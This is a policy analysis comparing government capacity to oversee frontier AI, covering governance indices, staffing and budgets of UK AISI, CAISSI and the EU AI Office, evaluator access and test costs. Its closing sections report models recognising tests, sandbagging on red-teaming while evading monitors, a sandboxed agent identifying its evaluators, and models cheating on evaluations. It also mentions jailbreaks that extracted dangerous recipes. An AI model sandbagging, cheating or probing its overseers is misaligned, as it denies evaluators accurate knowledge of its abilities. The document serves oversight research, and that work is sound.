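The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index covers 174 economies. Its four components are digital infrastructure, human capital and labour-market policies, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. In the first edition, from 2024, Singapore ranked first and the United States third. Only the fourth component is close to oversight, and it concerns the general legal environment for digital business more than the testing of models. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026) examined IMF, OECD and World Bank figures for the United States, China and France, and found that they describe resources but largely do not measure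 whether institutions can correct a mistaken decision.

Indices that focus on governance can also reflect the strength of a country's AI industry. The *AGILE Index 2025* (2025), which rates AI governance in 40 countries, includes a country's level of AI development as one of its four pillars, so a strong industry can raise a government's score even if officials have no access to that industry's models.

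Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, come closer to what an overseer needs. They designed the framework around seven countries and the EU. An assessor gathers all of a government's official AI instruments up to a fixed date, then scores each detailed question from 1 (absent) to 5 (fully specified), citing the supporting provision. If the assessor cannot tell whether a provision exists, they leave the question out and report the gap, so a government does not lose marks merely because its documents are hard to find. The questions are grouped into 25 criteria in five categories. One criterion covers whether those who attack and audit models have enough independence and access, and whether bad results lead to repairs. Another covers whether the responsible body has a mandate, authority, staff, expertise and stable funding.

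The framework's default weights give little credit for institutional capacity. Each category counts for 20% of the total, and criteria share their category's weight equally. Institutional capacity is one of six criteria in its category, so it counts for 3.3%, while economic growth is one of five and counts for 4%. Raising a government's institutional capacity score from 1 to 5 would add only 0.13 points to its overall score. Prabhakar and colleagues do recommend reading the categories separately, and they state that the framework assesses policy on paper, not whether enforcement succeeds. It could be used to establish that the EU AI Office has a legal right to inspect a model, for instance, but not that its staff would understand what they found.

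The AI indices measure such different things that their results unsurprisingly differ. *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (Albayaydh and Flechais, 2026) cites a comparison of seven leading AI readiness indices whose average correlations with one another were only 33% to 47%.

### Five countries under different weights

The same five countries come out in a different order on each index.

| | Hanson and Sigman, 2010 | Government Effectiveness | Oxford Insights, 2025 |
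|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14th | below 17th | 1st |
| United Kingdom | 15th | below 17th | 3rd |
| Netherlands | 6th | 15th | 4th |
| Singapore | 22nd | 1st | 7th |
| China | 67th | 53rd | 8th |

Singapore's two general rankings probably differ because Hanson and Sigman count tax revenue as a share of the economy, and Singapore chooses to keep taxes low. The United Kingdom ranks third for AI readiness, but it fell to 21st of 133 countries in the 2026 Chandler Good Government Index, according to PR Newswire's *Global Governance Performance Hits Five-Year High, But Fiscal Pressures Remain* (2026).

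China's rank is especially uncertain. It rose from 23rd to 8th in one year on the Oxford Insights index, and Iida and colleagues think it should probably be higher still, because outsiders can see little of what its government does. A low score may therefore reflect secrecy rather than weak state capacity.

Iida and colleagues publish every country's score on each pillar, so anyone can recalculate the ranking with other weights. The next table gives the published rank and three alternatives, each based on an unweighted average. The first averages all six pillars, the second only governance and resilience, and the third only the AI infrastructure pillar and the development and diffusion pillar. Scores out of 100 are in brackets.

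| | Published rank | All six pillars | Governance and resilience | Infrastructure and development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1st | 1st (87.7) | 14th (80.4) | 1st (90.0) |
| United Kingdom | 3rd | 3rd (80.9) | 3rd (87.8) | 5th (70.5) |
| Netherlands | 4th | 6th (79.9) | 13th (80.4) | 11th (66.2) |
| Singapore | 7th | 9th (78.5) | joint 18th (77.4) | 7th (69.3) |
| China | 8th | 12th (77.2) | 7th (84.2) | 2nd (76.5) |

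Only the United Kingdom stays in the top five in every version of the ranking. The United States leads because of its industry and infrastructure, but drops to 14th when only governance and resilience count. Denmark, 11th in the published ranking, then comes first, and Singapore ties with Argentina, which Oxford Insights ranks 56th. China is 12th on the plain average, largely because it scores only 49 for public sector adoption. Without that pillar, it overtakes Singapore and the Netherlands. The pillar measures how widely officials use AI, which is weak evidence of whether they can inspect it.

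The two pillars in the second alternative, governance and resilience, are poor evidence of ability, although it looks like the best of the four alternatives for judging oversight. The United States ranks 27th on governance alone, behind Malta, Uruguay and the Philippines, none of which is known for testing frontier models. Kenya scores higher than the Netherlands on resilience. Adding policy capacity would not help, because Egypt and Serbia both score 100 on that pillar and Switzerland scores 39, although Switzerland ranks second in the world for Government Effectiveness. Policy capacity seems to reward governments for publishing AI plans, which a competent state may not have done. Changing the weights cannot solve this, because none of the six pillars measures whether officials can find a dangerous capability in a model.

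### Differences between agencies in the same state

Fukuyama's objection to scoring whole countries would hold even if every indicator were relevant. In *Bureaucratic Capacity and Political Autonomy within National States* (2017), the political scientists Katherine Bersch, Sérgio Praça and Matthew Taylor compared federal agencies in Brazil, Fukuyama's example, instead of asking experts about the country as a whole. They measured capacity using personnel data, such as pay, length of service and the share of staff in specialised careers, and autonomy by how far members of political parties had filled an agency's posts.

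Personnel records from Brazil's government revealed what researchers call an "archipelago of excellence". Agencies such as the central bank had well-paid specialists who stayed for years, while others had weaker careers and more party appointees. Hanson and Sigman rank Brazil 48th for 2010, but a single national rank describes neither kind of agency well. Personnel records also avoid some of the problems with perception-based measures, since a salary does not depend on a rater's opinion, but they still measure only inputs.

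A calculation with invented figures shows how much this matters when comparing countries. Suppose agencies in two countries vary around their national averages with a standard deviation of one point, and the first country's average is half a point higher. An agency picked at random from the second country will be better than one picked at random from the first 36% of the time. An AI institute is also far from a random pick, because ministers may give a new body exceptional pay rules and experienced leaders, or neglect it. The United States and the United Kingdom are neighbours in Hanson and Sigman's ranking, yet UK AISI has had a much larger budget than its American counterpart in the Commerce Department.

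## Counts of staff, money, computing power and legal powers

A national score cannot describe a single agency, but an agency's staff, money and powers can be counted. Fukuyama would call most of these counts input measures. They differ widely between governments. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, although the United States is home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

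| | UK AISI | CAISSI | EU AI Office's safety unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff (2026) | about 200, over 100 of them technical | probably fewer than 70 | 36 to just over 40, most of them technical |
| Yearly budget | £66m, about $89m (2026) | $10m, plus about $5m from a loan (fiscal year 2026) | €46.5m for the whole AI Office at its start (2024) |
| Top pay for specialists | £145,000, about $195,000 (2026) | about $195,000, more for a few (2025) | about $120,000, lightly taxed (2025) |
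| Public computing power | priority on national supercomputers | no reserved share known | no reserved share known |
| Power to compel access | none | none | since August 2026 |
| Founded | November 2023 | November 2023 | June 2024 |

Figures for other countries are much less complete, and not enough to rank them. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) lists similar institutes in Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore, and South Korea has had one since November 2024. Canada's government launched its institute the same month with C$50 million over five years, somewhat less per year than CAISSI gets. China's body, created in February 2025, is a network of existing universities and laboratories, so it would be hard to say who counts as its staff.

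### Money and people

The AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million per financial year on its website. CAISSI's $10 million is about one-ninth of that. The Washington think tank IFP puts CAISSI's funding for the 2026 fiscal year at about $15 million because it includes half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. That would raise the ratio to one-sixth, but the loan covered only 2025 and 2026, so $10 million is the better guide to what CAISSI can rely on.

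Some comparisons mix annual sums with multi-year totals. The New York Times sets the £360 million of public money behind the British institute beside the $10 million that CAISSI will receive this year. The £360 million presumably covers several years, so the ratio of annual funding is probably lower than the 48 to one these figures suggest. The effect of the additional £120 million for the institute in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) also depends on the period it covers. It would raise the annual budget by about 60% if spread over three years, or 30% over six.

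CAISSI is small even within its parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), a request from members of Congress for more money, records that Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion, including $55 million for AI. CAISSI received about half of one percent of the total. For fiscal 2027 the administration requested $27 million for CAISSI. NIST (2026) lists a requested increase of $17.0 million for AI across the institute, so CAISSI would presumably get most of it. A House bill would authorise $20 million for CAISSI, the most that House rules allowed. Representative Jay Obernolte offered an amendment to raise this to $100 million but withdrew it because, FedScoop reported, it wasn't possible to know exactly what CAISSI would need.

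Headcounts are even less consistent. UK AISI reported about 250 people in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. But Civil Service's *Director AISI*, a 2026 job advertisement, gives about 200, over 100 of them technical. Either the institute lost a fifth of its people while adding technical staff, or the two counts treat contractors and staff on loan differently. The technical figure seems more dependable, since DSIT (2026), the annual report of the institute's parent department, is consistent with it.

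Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. This implies that CAISI has fewer than 70 people, which is the best available estimate.

The EU figures differ by only a few people. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the safety unit in July. Earlier in the year, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Parliament that the unit had over 40, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Using the whole office's figure of 140 would be a more serious mistake, because it includes lawyers, economists and administrative assistants, as well as staff in units that promote robotics or the use of AI in health care.

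### How much would be enough

IFP estimated how many staff CAISI would need for each task that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gives it. IFP based the estimates on conversations with people at evaluation organisations and assumed each employee would cost $350,000 a year, including overheads. It put the cost of a minimal centre at $26 million and of one able to do everything in the plan at $84 million. On IFP's assumptions, the larger budget would pay for roughly 185 people, and it includes $24.6 million to develop tests and standards and $13.7 million to run tests and follow AI developments. The present budget of $10 million would pay for 28 people, with nothing left for computing.

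IFP notes that $84 million is in line with similar organisations. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because IFP had already checked its staffing estimates against UK AISI's. IFP also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to testing as the United Kingdom does. That sum is not a sensible target, because testing a model costs about the same in both countries, however large the rest of the government is.

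IFP assumes that tests, once built, can run for many years before they need major updates, so engineers can move on to other work. This assumption probably makes IFP's estimate too low. By May 2026, little more than a year after METR introduced the time horizon, its tasks could no longer reliably measure the best models. An agency that had to replace its hardest tests every year would need to keep most of those engineers.

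### Winning and losing specialists

UK AISI pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 a year (about $195,000), according to The New York Times. The top of the normal federal pay scale in Washington is $195,200, and CAISI can exceed it for a few senior scientists. The British institute has at least three times as many staff. The size of the budget explains much more of that difference than the pay ceilings, which are too close together to account for it.

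Top EU salaries are worth less than the top London salary, but the gap after tax is much smaller than the advertised figures suggest. The EU job advertisements that Transformer examined in 2025 offered $55,000 to $120,000. Someone on £145,000 in London keeps about £89,000, or roughly $119,000, after income tax and national insurance. That is almost the same as the top EU salary before tax, and EU staff pay only a little tax, to the Union.

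No government comes close to matching what the companies pay. Transformer reports that technical staff at the leading developers can easily earn seven figures, and in some cases hundreds of millions of dollars. A $100 million package, even spread over four years, would cost more each year than CAISI's entire appropriation. Some people still choose government work. The New York Times found that many of UK AISI's staff had turned down multimillion-dollar offers, and that some described the job as a government "tour of duty".

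Having to sell shares may deter candidates more than government salaries do. Ian Hogarth, who chairs UK AISI, invested early in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the institute to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 it seemed that it might soon be worth $900 billion. At that valuation, a £10,000 stake held since the start of 2023 would be worth over £2 million, before allowing for new shares issued since. An engineer who has to sell shares in a developer to take a government job gives up any such growth, and civil service pay scales cannot make up for it.

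Hiring rules are easier to change than pay. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how the British rules changed. The law normally requires fair and open competition for civil service posts, but AI specialists expect to go from application to starting work in about a week. In 2024 UK AISI asked for help, and the Commission, which enforces the rules, tried out "class approvals". These let the institute fill certain kinds of post without a full competition, as long as candidates pass several technical and behavioural interviews and the institute reports on whom it hires. The Commission began with a small number of posts, allowed more as the reports came in, and has since offered the arrangement to other organisations. UK AISI can also employ people of nearly any nationality in many technical roles.

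The EU has kept most of its usual hiring rules. According to Transformer, hiring takes several months and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) says the office expects to hire about 40 contract staff during 2027, if the budget allows. Applicants had to be EU citizens, know two EU languages and express interest by 8 September 2026. They go into a database, and when a post opens, the best matches may have to take a multiple-choice test before an interview. Someone who applied on the last day could therefore wait between four and sixteen months to start.

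Many of the posts filled by quick hiring are temporary. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists UK AISI's head of testing on a temporary appointment approved for 24 months. The new EU contracts last one year and can be extended to six in total. An agency with 100 specialists who stay two years on average must hire 50 a year to remain the same size. If each needs six months to learn the work, the equivalent of 25 are learning at any time. Raising the average stay to four years would halve both numbers without increasing headcount.

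American agencies can also borrow people temporarily, either from other parts of government or, under a law on staff exchanges, from universities and similar bodies. IFP considers these loans piecemeal and says they could not sustain even its minimal version of CAISSI.

Some specialists move from one public body to another, which doesn't increase the total supply. At least two people moved from the EU AI Office to UK AISI in 2025, and one of the EU safety unit's early recruits had come from UK AISI. UK AISI's former director, Ollie Ilott, became interim head of AI for the whole department. Dunton (2026) reported in *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG* that the permanent salary for that post was up to £174,000. In October 2026 the US administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move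 to White House* (2026). Losing three senior people affects an organisation of fewer than 70 much more than one of 200.

CAISI has also lost two directors this year. One of them, a former Anthropic researcher, lasted four days. Transformer reports that hostility to Anthropic was part of the reason. If so, other experts from Anthropic may well hesitate to apply, and people learn to test frontier models at only a few companies.

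### Computing power that evaluators can use

On its website, UK AISI promises priority access to over £1.5 billion of computing power. That figure is the value of the whole national programme, whose machines the institute shares with other researchers. The best known is Isambard-AI, a supercomputer with about 5,400 Nvidia chips that opened at the University of Bristol in July 2025. Even a 5% share would give the institute about 270 chips around the clock, which is plenty to run a large open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) and develop automated attacks, but far too few to train a frontier model.

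The American and European equivalents mainly serve other users. The National AI Research Resource, which began as a pilot in January 2024, gives academics and teachers time on computers that agencies and companies contribute. The EU gives scientists and businesses time on its supercomputers, including JUPITER in Germany. An evaluator could probably get time on either, but a body that must test a model in the few weeks before its release cannot wait for an ordinary round of applications.

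None of these machines helps much with the most important tests, because developers keep the weights of their best models on their own servers, and evaluators send questions and receive answers. However many chips a government owns, it can run only as many attempts at a closed model as the company allows or the agency can pay for, so the relevant resource is credit with the developer. Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab, a separate body from UK AISI, will receive up to £200 million in such credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. That is up to three times UK AISI's annual budget, though the credits cost the companies less than their face value. They may be useful for research on detecting pathogens, but a similar gift to an agency that judges the same companies' models would make it awkwardly dependent on them.

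IFP sets aside relatively little for computing. By the proportions it gives, computing would get about $5.7 million of its $84 million budget and $1.8 million of the $26 million one. METR's procedure takes about 1,000 runs per model. If each run cost $500, a figure invented for illustration, the smaller budget would pay for three models a year and the larger for eleven, with no computing money left for other work. UK AISI has worked faster than either of those rates. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) counted over 30 models in two years, or about 15 a year. The cost of each test is also likely to rise, because UK AISI now warns that low-budget tests can understate what a model can do, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

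### From decision to first test

In April 2023, British ministers announced the £100 million taskforce that later became UK AISI. The US government announced its institute in November 2023. At the start of February 2024, Euronews (2024) reported the European Commission's staffing plan. The next table counts months from those dates.

| Months from the announcement or plan to | UK AISI | CAISSI | EU AI Office |
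|---|---|---|---|
| first leader or hiring round | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| first model tests | 7 | 12 (first published test before a release) | 30 (first power to compel one) |
| size in mid-2026 | over 100 technical staff after 39 | probably fewer than 70 staff after 32 | 36 to just over 40 in the safety unit after 29 |

All three began recruiting within three months, so finding their first few staff was not what held them back. The British body was testing models by November 2023. The American body published its first test of an unreleased model a year later, after testing a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet jointly with the British body. It may have run unpublished tests before that.

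The EU's slower growth began with its budget. The Commission told member states that it would need some 100 staff, 20 from elsewhere in the Commission and 80 from outside, but that it was not counting on any additional money before 2028. By May the planned number had risen, and Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024) reported that the office would have more than 140 staff when it opened on 16 June 2024. A year after the launch it had a little over 100, according to data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office*. In the autumn of 2025 it had more than 125 and hoped to recruit another 35 by the end of the year. In 2026 Virkkunen told Parliament that it had a little over 140, so the office took about two years to reach the size planned for its opening.

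Senior posts took longest to fill. More than a year after the launch, the safety unit had no permanent head and the office had no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's post had closed in December 2024. By then the office had hired 27 technology specialists in two rounds, so junior experts were starting work without the people meant to direct them.

UK AISI's growth has slowed too. It gained about 90 technical staff in the 28 months to August 2025 and passed 100 during the following year. The official figure is only a minimum, so the total may now be well above 100, but even a doubling would fall far short of the growth in time horizons over the same months. Staff numbers need not grow as fast as time horizons, because one good test can be used on many models and evaluators can use AI in their own work. Still, an agency cannot plan to keep up with this rate of change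 by hiring alone.

### Legal powers and the jobs each body fills

UK AISI is the best-staffed of the three bodies, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it depends on developers' goodwill and that only legislation could change this. CAISSI also works through voluntary agreements, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, and Transformer adds that no one in the federal government or at the companies is legally required to listen to it. Since 2 August 2026, the EU AI Office has been able to demand documents, conduct evaluations and request access to models, and companies that refuse risk fines of up to 3% of their worldwide turnover.

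In the deterrence formula, Britain has spent money on raising the chance that an inspection finds a defect, while the EU has legislated for inspections and penalties. The EU's 2027 call for new posts fits that choice. It seeks technology specialists, but also lawyers, paralegals and operations staff to keep case files, track deadlines and notice when a company misses one. An auditor needs these people as much as it needs engineers, while UK AISI needs fewer of them because it has no cases to bring. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the compliance and safety units needed at least 200 staff between them, more than the whole office has now.

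None of the three bodies has staff whose job is to license frontier models. A draft American bill would have CAISSI license private auditors, much as Hadfield and Clark propose, but its sponsors have not yet introduced it.

### What the counts leave out

The skill of a government's staff may matter more than their number. The New York Times watched four UK AISI experts extract a recipe for anthrax from a chatbot that had at first refused, using an algorithm that sent it thousands of prompts. The same team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. A hundred engineers who had never attacked a model might have found nothing, but they would look at least as good in a table of staff counts.

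A headcount can also count the same person twice. Jade Leung is both UK AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, and the head of NIST is also CAISI's acting director. These dual roles may give an institute influence, but they leave its leaders less time for the institute's work.

Outside help, by contrast, adds capacity that headcounts do not include. In October 2026 the company Scale published DualChem, a test of AI models' chemistry risks that it built with CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). American evaluators also use Inspect, free testing software that UK AISI developed, so part of the British budget supports tests abroad. The EU's cybersecurity agency, which Anthropic has offered access to its Mythos model, helps the AI Office, but its employees are not counted among the office's 140 staff.

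Secret work is the largest gap in the public counts. Transformer observed that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISSI. CAISSI may have found nothing, though it has some highly regarded researchers, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI. It may equally have shared its findings only with officials, since the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments in June 2026. The National Security Agency also works on AI but does not publish its budget or staff numbers, and IFP expects the departments of Energy and Homeland Security to help develop tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. UK AISI works with British intelligence agencies and took its interim director from one of them. The public counts are therefore minimums for the United States and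 the United Kingdom. They are probably closer to complete for the EU, which has no signals intelligence agency of its own.

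## Technical tests: what access and computing power let an evaluator find

A well-staffed agency can still miss a danger if the company gives it too little access to the model, or if its tests stop before the model has had a fair chance to succeed. In one recent experiment, a model's time horizon rose about sixfold when evaluators gave it a larger computing budget. Test results therefore depend on the evaluator's access and computing budget as well as on the model.

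### What each level of access allows

Companies decide how much outsiders can see of a closed model, one whose weights are kept private. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that audits relied too heavily on black-box access, which lets an auditor only send inputs and read outputs. Two later groups described the alternatives in detail, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* and Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. Hurel and colleagues wrote for RUSI, a British defence think tank, with support from Google and advice from 39 experts. They considered access for private evaluators rather than government regulators, but most of the technical points apply to both. All three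 works are reviews or consultations, so they are better evidence of which techniques each kind of access permits than of how many extra dangers those techniques find.

Any government can test a public product without the company's permission, as long as the company doesn't close its account. The results show what ordinary customers can get the model to do. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that such tests are easy to repeat and reflect how the system behaves in practice. But safeguards can hide what the model could do without them, and Charnock and colleagues warn that request limits may leave too few results for reliable statistics. The tests also come after release, when a dangerous model may already have done harm.

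Early access through a programming interface lets evaluators run the same tests while the company can still delay the launch. These tests cannot prove that a danger is absent, because nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. If a model misbehaves in one of every 10,000 conversations, an evaluator needs about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Casper and colleagues add that black-box tests are unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input.

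Evaluators often have little time, too. UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. The company may also keep changing the model. UK AISI tested one version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before release and later received a newer one. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version completed both of the institute's cyber ranges (simulated networks that a model must break into), including one that no model had completed before.

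To measure what the model itself can do, evaluators need a version without safeguards. This may be a model that the company has not trained to refuse requests, or the ordinary model with its classifiers (filters that block dangerous inputs and outputs) switched off. If the public version gives useful answers to 5 of 100 dangerous questions and the version without safeguards gives 80, the public is relying on the safeguards. A score of 6 without safeguards would instead suggest that the model has little dangerous knowledge and that the safeguards hardly matter. The AI Security Institute switches off classifiers in its cyber tests for this reason, and was doing so in August when agents under test acted against real people and organisations.

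Evaluators still have to attack the public version to learn how well its safeguards hold. The result is usually a measure of the effort needed to defeat them rather than a pass or fail. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes a fortyfold difference between two models released six months apart in the expert effort needed to defeat their safeguards for certain kinds of request. The institute found weaknesses in every system it tested.

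Reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering, help evaluators understand why it failed. A trace may show that the model had the correct answer but deliberately withheld it, or that it misinterpreted the task. Companies sometimes provide only summaries, which can omit the reasoning that explains the failure. Even a complete trace need not mention everything that influenced the answer, so a trace without suspicious reasoning is weaker evidence than one with it.

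Evaluators can find out much more with access to a model's internals. If they can see the probability the model gives to each possible next word, they can sometimes estimate rare outputs directly, without waiting for one to turn up in 30,000 conversations. If they can fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples), they can bring out abilities that it does not normally display. With the weights, or tools that let them use the weights on the company's servers without copying them, they can also look for internal signs of deception and search far more efficiently for inputs that cause failures. Even with this access, they may not understand the model, as Rost's argument about opacity implies. Deeper access also carries more risk for the company. Hurel and colleagues judge permission to alter a model's internals the riskiest kind, since a malicious or careless evaluator could corrupt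 the model.

Company records can answer questions that testing cannot, such as what data went into the model, or whether the company reported only results obtained with safeguards switched on. Charnock and colleagues note that companies sometimes offer much less than their records. OpenAI, for instance, gave METR a statement that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. An auditor has to take such a statement on trust, but could check it against full transcripts. Records will not, however, show a danger that the company never looked for.

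More access of one kind does not give an evaluator the other kinds. In Casper and colleagues' scheme, an evaluator with the weights still cannot assess the training methods, and one with all the documents cannot run any tests. The usual labels are also unreliable, because Charnock and colleagues count complete reasoning traces as black-box access, while Hurel and colleagues count them as grey-box, one level higher. A government negotiating with a company would do better to list exactly what access it wants than to rely on these labels.

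### How effort changes the result

Evaluators pay for each token (a fragment of a word) that a model reads or writes, and they usually limit the number of tokens per attempt. A model that reaches the limit fails the task, even if it was close to finishing.

UK AISI and the security company Irregular gave models 10 to 50 times the usual token budgets on hacking tasks. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that about 8% of the institute's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In the institute's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a little over five points per doubling, so an evaluator who wants another five points must roughly double the budget again.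 *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found the same pattern on the cyber ranges, with no sign of the gains levelling off.

The effect is much weaker in some fields. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. They recorded the models' scores at the usual budget, then let them continue.

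| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (software) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

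The software gains are small partly because the usual budgets are already large. On HealthBench, by contrast, models stopped improving almost at once, even though the budget rose more than 600-fold. The mathematics figure comes from only 12 problems, and gains varied widely between models.

Models also did better when they could try again. On Humanity's Last Exam, further attempts added 9.3 points when the model received no feedback and 25.2 when it learned whether each answer was right. Whether a real user would get such feedback depends on the danger being tested. A hacker usually finds out quickly whether an attack has worked, but someone following a laboratory procedure may not. McFadyen and colleagues also counted a task as solved if any answer was correct, and scores on most benchmarks fell when they counted only the first or last answer. Lenient test conditions and scoring can therefore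 overstate what an ordinary user would get from a model, while overly strict ones can understate what a determined expert could get.

Small token budgets can also make progress look slower than it is. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of hacking task that models complete 80% of the time. For frontier models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from about 2 hours to 14, and made the trend over the past year about 60% steeper. The 14-hour figure is rough. In May the institute's longest task took an expert 12 hours, and the institute said that without the lower limit, models succeeded too often for it to calculate an estimate. Still, it is clear enough that larger budgets raise the estimate. Newer models also gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, so an agency that kept the same budget each year would increasingly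 underestimate them without noticing.

Better scaffolds also improve a model's test results, though perhaps by less than they used to. UK AISI found that in late 2024 the best scaffolds raised success on a standard software benchmark by almost 40% compared with a basic one. By 2025 the gap was narrowing, possibly because the benchmark had become too easy.

### What a test costs

The computing cost of a test is

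tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × price per token.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token run with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 at about $85, or $0.85 per million tokens. UK AISI has 96 narrow cyber tasks, each testing a specific skill, and normally runs each task ten times. The next table uses these figures, except in the last row, which is hypothetical. That row assumes 20 tasks that would each take a person about a week, because UK AISI finds that work of that length needs billions of tokens.

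| Test of one model | Tasks | Attempts per task | Tokens per attempt | Maximum cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow cyber tasks, small budget | 96 | 10 | 2.5 million | $2,040 |
| Narrow cyber tasks, large budget | 96 | 10 | 50 million | $40,800 |
| Two cyber ranges | 2 | 10 | 100 million | $1,700 |
| Week-long tasks (invented) | 20 | 10 | 2 billion | $340,000 |

Actual costs are often lower because many attempts finish early. With a 50-million-token limit, UK AISI paid about $10 per attempt on average and never more than $60. At that average, the second row would cost about $9,600.

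Six people working on the model for three weeks would add about $121,000 in staff costs, at the $350,000 a year per person that IFP assumed for CAISSI. Staff would account for more than nine-tenths of the total for the narrow tasks and ranges together, but computing would account for about three-quarters once the week-long tasks are included. At 15 models a year, UK AISI's average in its first two years, computing for the week-long tasks alone would cost $5.1 million, or half of CAISSI's annual budget. Computing could therefore become the largest expense for an agency that sets longer tasks as models improve.

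Evaluators can economise by finding the budget at which the cost per success is lowest. Irregular suggests calculating this cost by dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. It falls at first as the budget rises, then climbs once the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. UK AISI has also released a tool that stops repeating a test when the result is precise enough.

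The calculation leaves out the cost of making the tests. To learn how long the 20 week-long tasks take people, an agency might time three experts on each, which would cost about $400,000 at the same rate of pay. It could reuse the tasks for many models, but perhaps not for long. Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra have already beaten the hardest cyber range UK AISI has built.

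### When models recognise a test

All these methods depend on the model behaving in a test as it would elsewhere, but Rost points out that frontier models can often recognise a test. A model that does so may hide an ability, so a low score no longer shows that it is harmless. It may behave well because it expects to be watched. It may also break a rule because it thinks nothing real is at stake, which makes it look worse than it is.

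Repeating the test may not help. Suppose a model could complete a dangerous task in 60% of attempts, but fails on purpose whenever it recognises a test, which happens 80% of the time. If whether it recognises the test on one attempt is independent of the others, evaluators who try ten times have a 72% chance of seeing at least one success. But if something in the test environment gives the test away, the model will recognise it on every attempt or on none. The chance then falls to about 20%, and running more attempts won't raise it.

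Test environments do contain such clues. In April 2026, UK AISI placed an AI agent in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment, and tried to conceal where the agent was running. The agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and worked out a timeline of some of the institute's research.

It is less certain whether models use such knowledge to underperform, but the evidence has become more worrying. In December 2025, UK AISI reported that models could sometimes underperform strategically when told to, but that it had no evidence of them doing so spontaneously. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, November 2026) described a model that did underperform on safety research, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. This does not establish that the model was responding to a test, but evaluators can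 no longer assume that a frontier model is performing as well as it can.

High scores need checking too, because a model may pass a test by cheating, without having the skill being tested. UK AISI found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. To detect it, someone has to read what the model did or build software that does so reliably.

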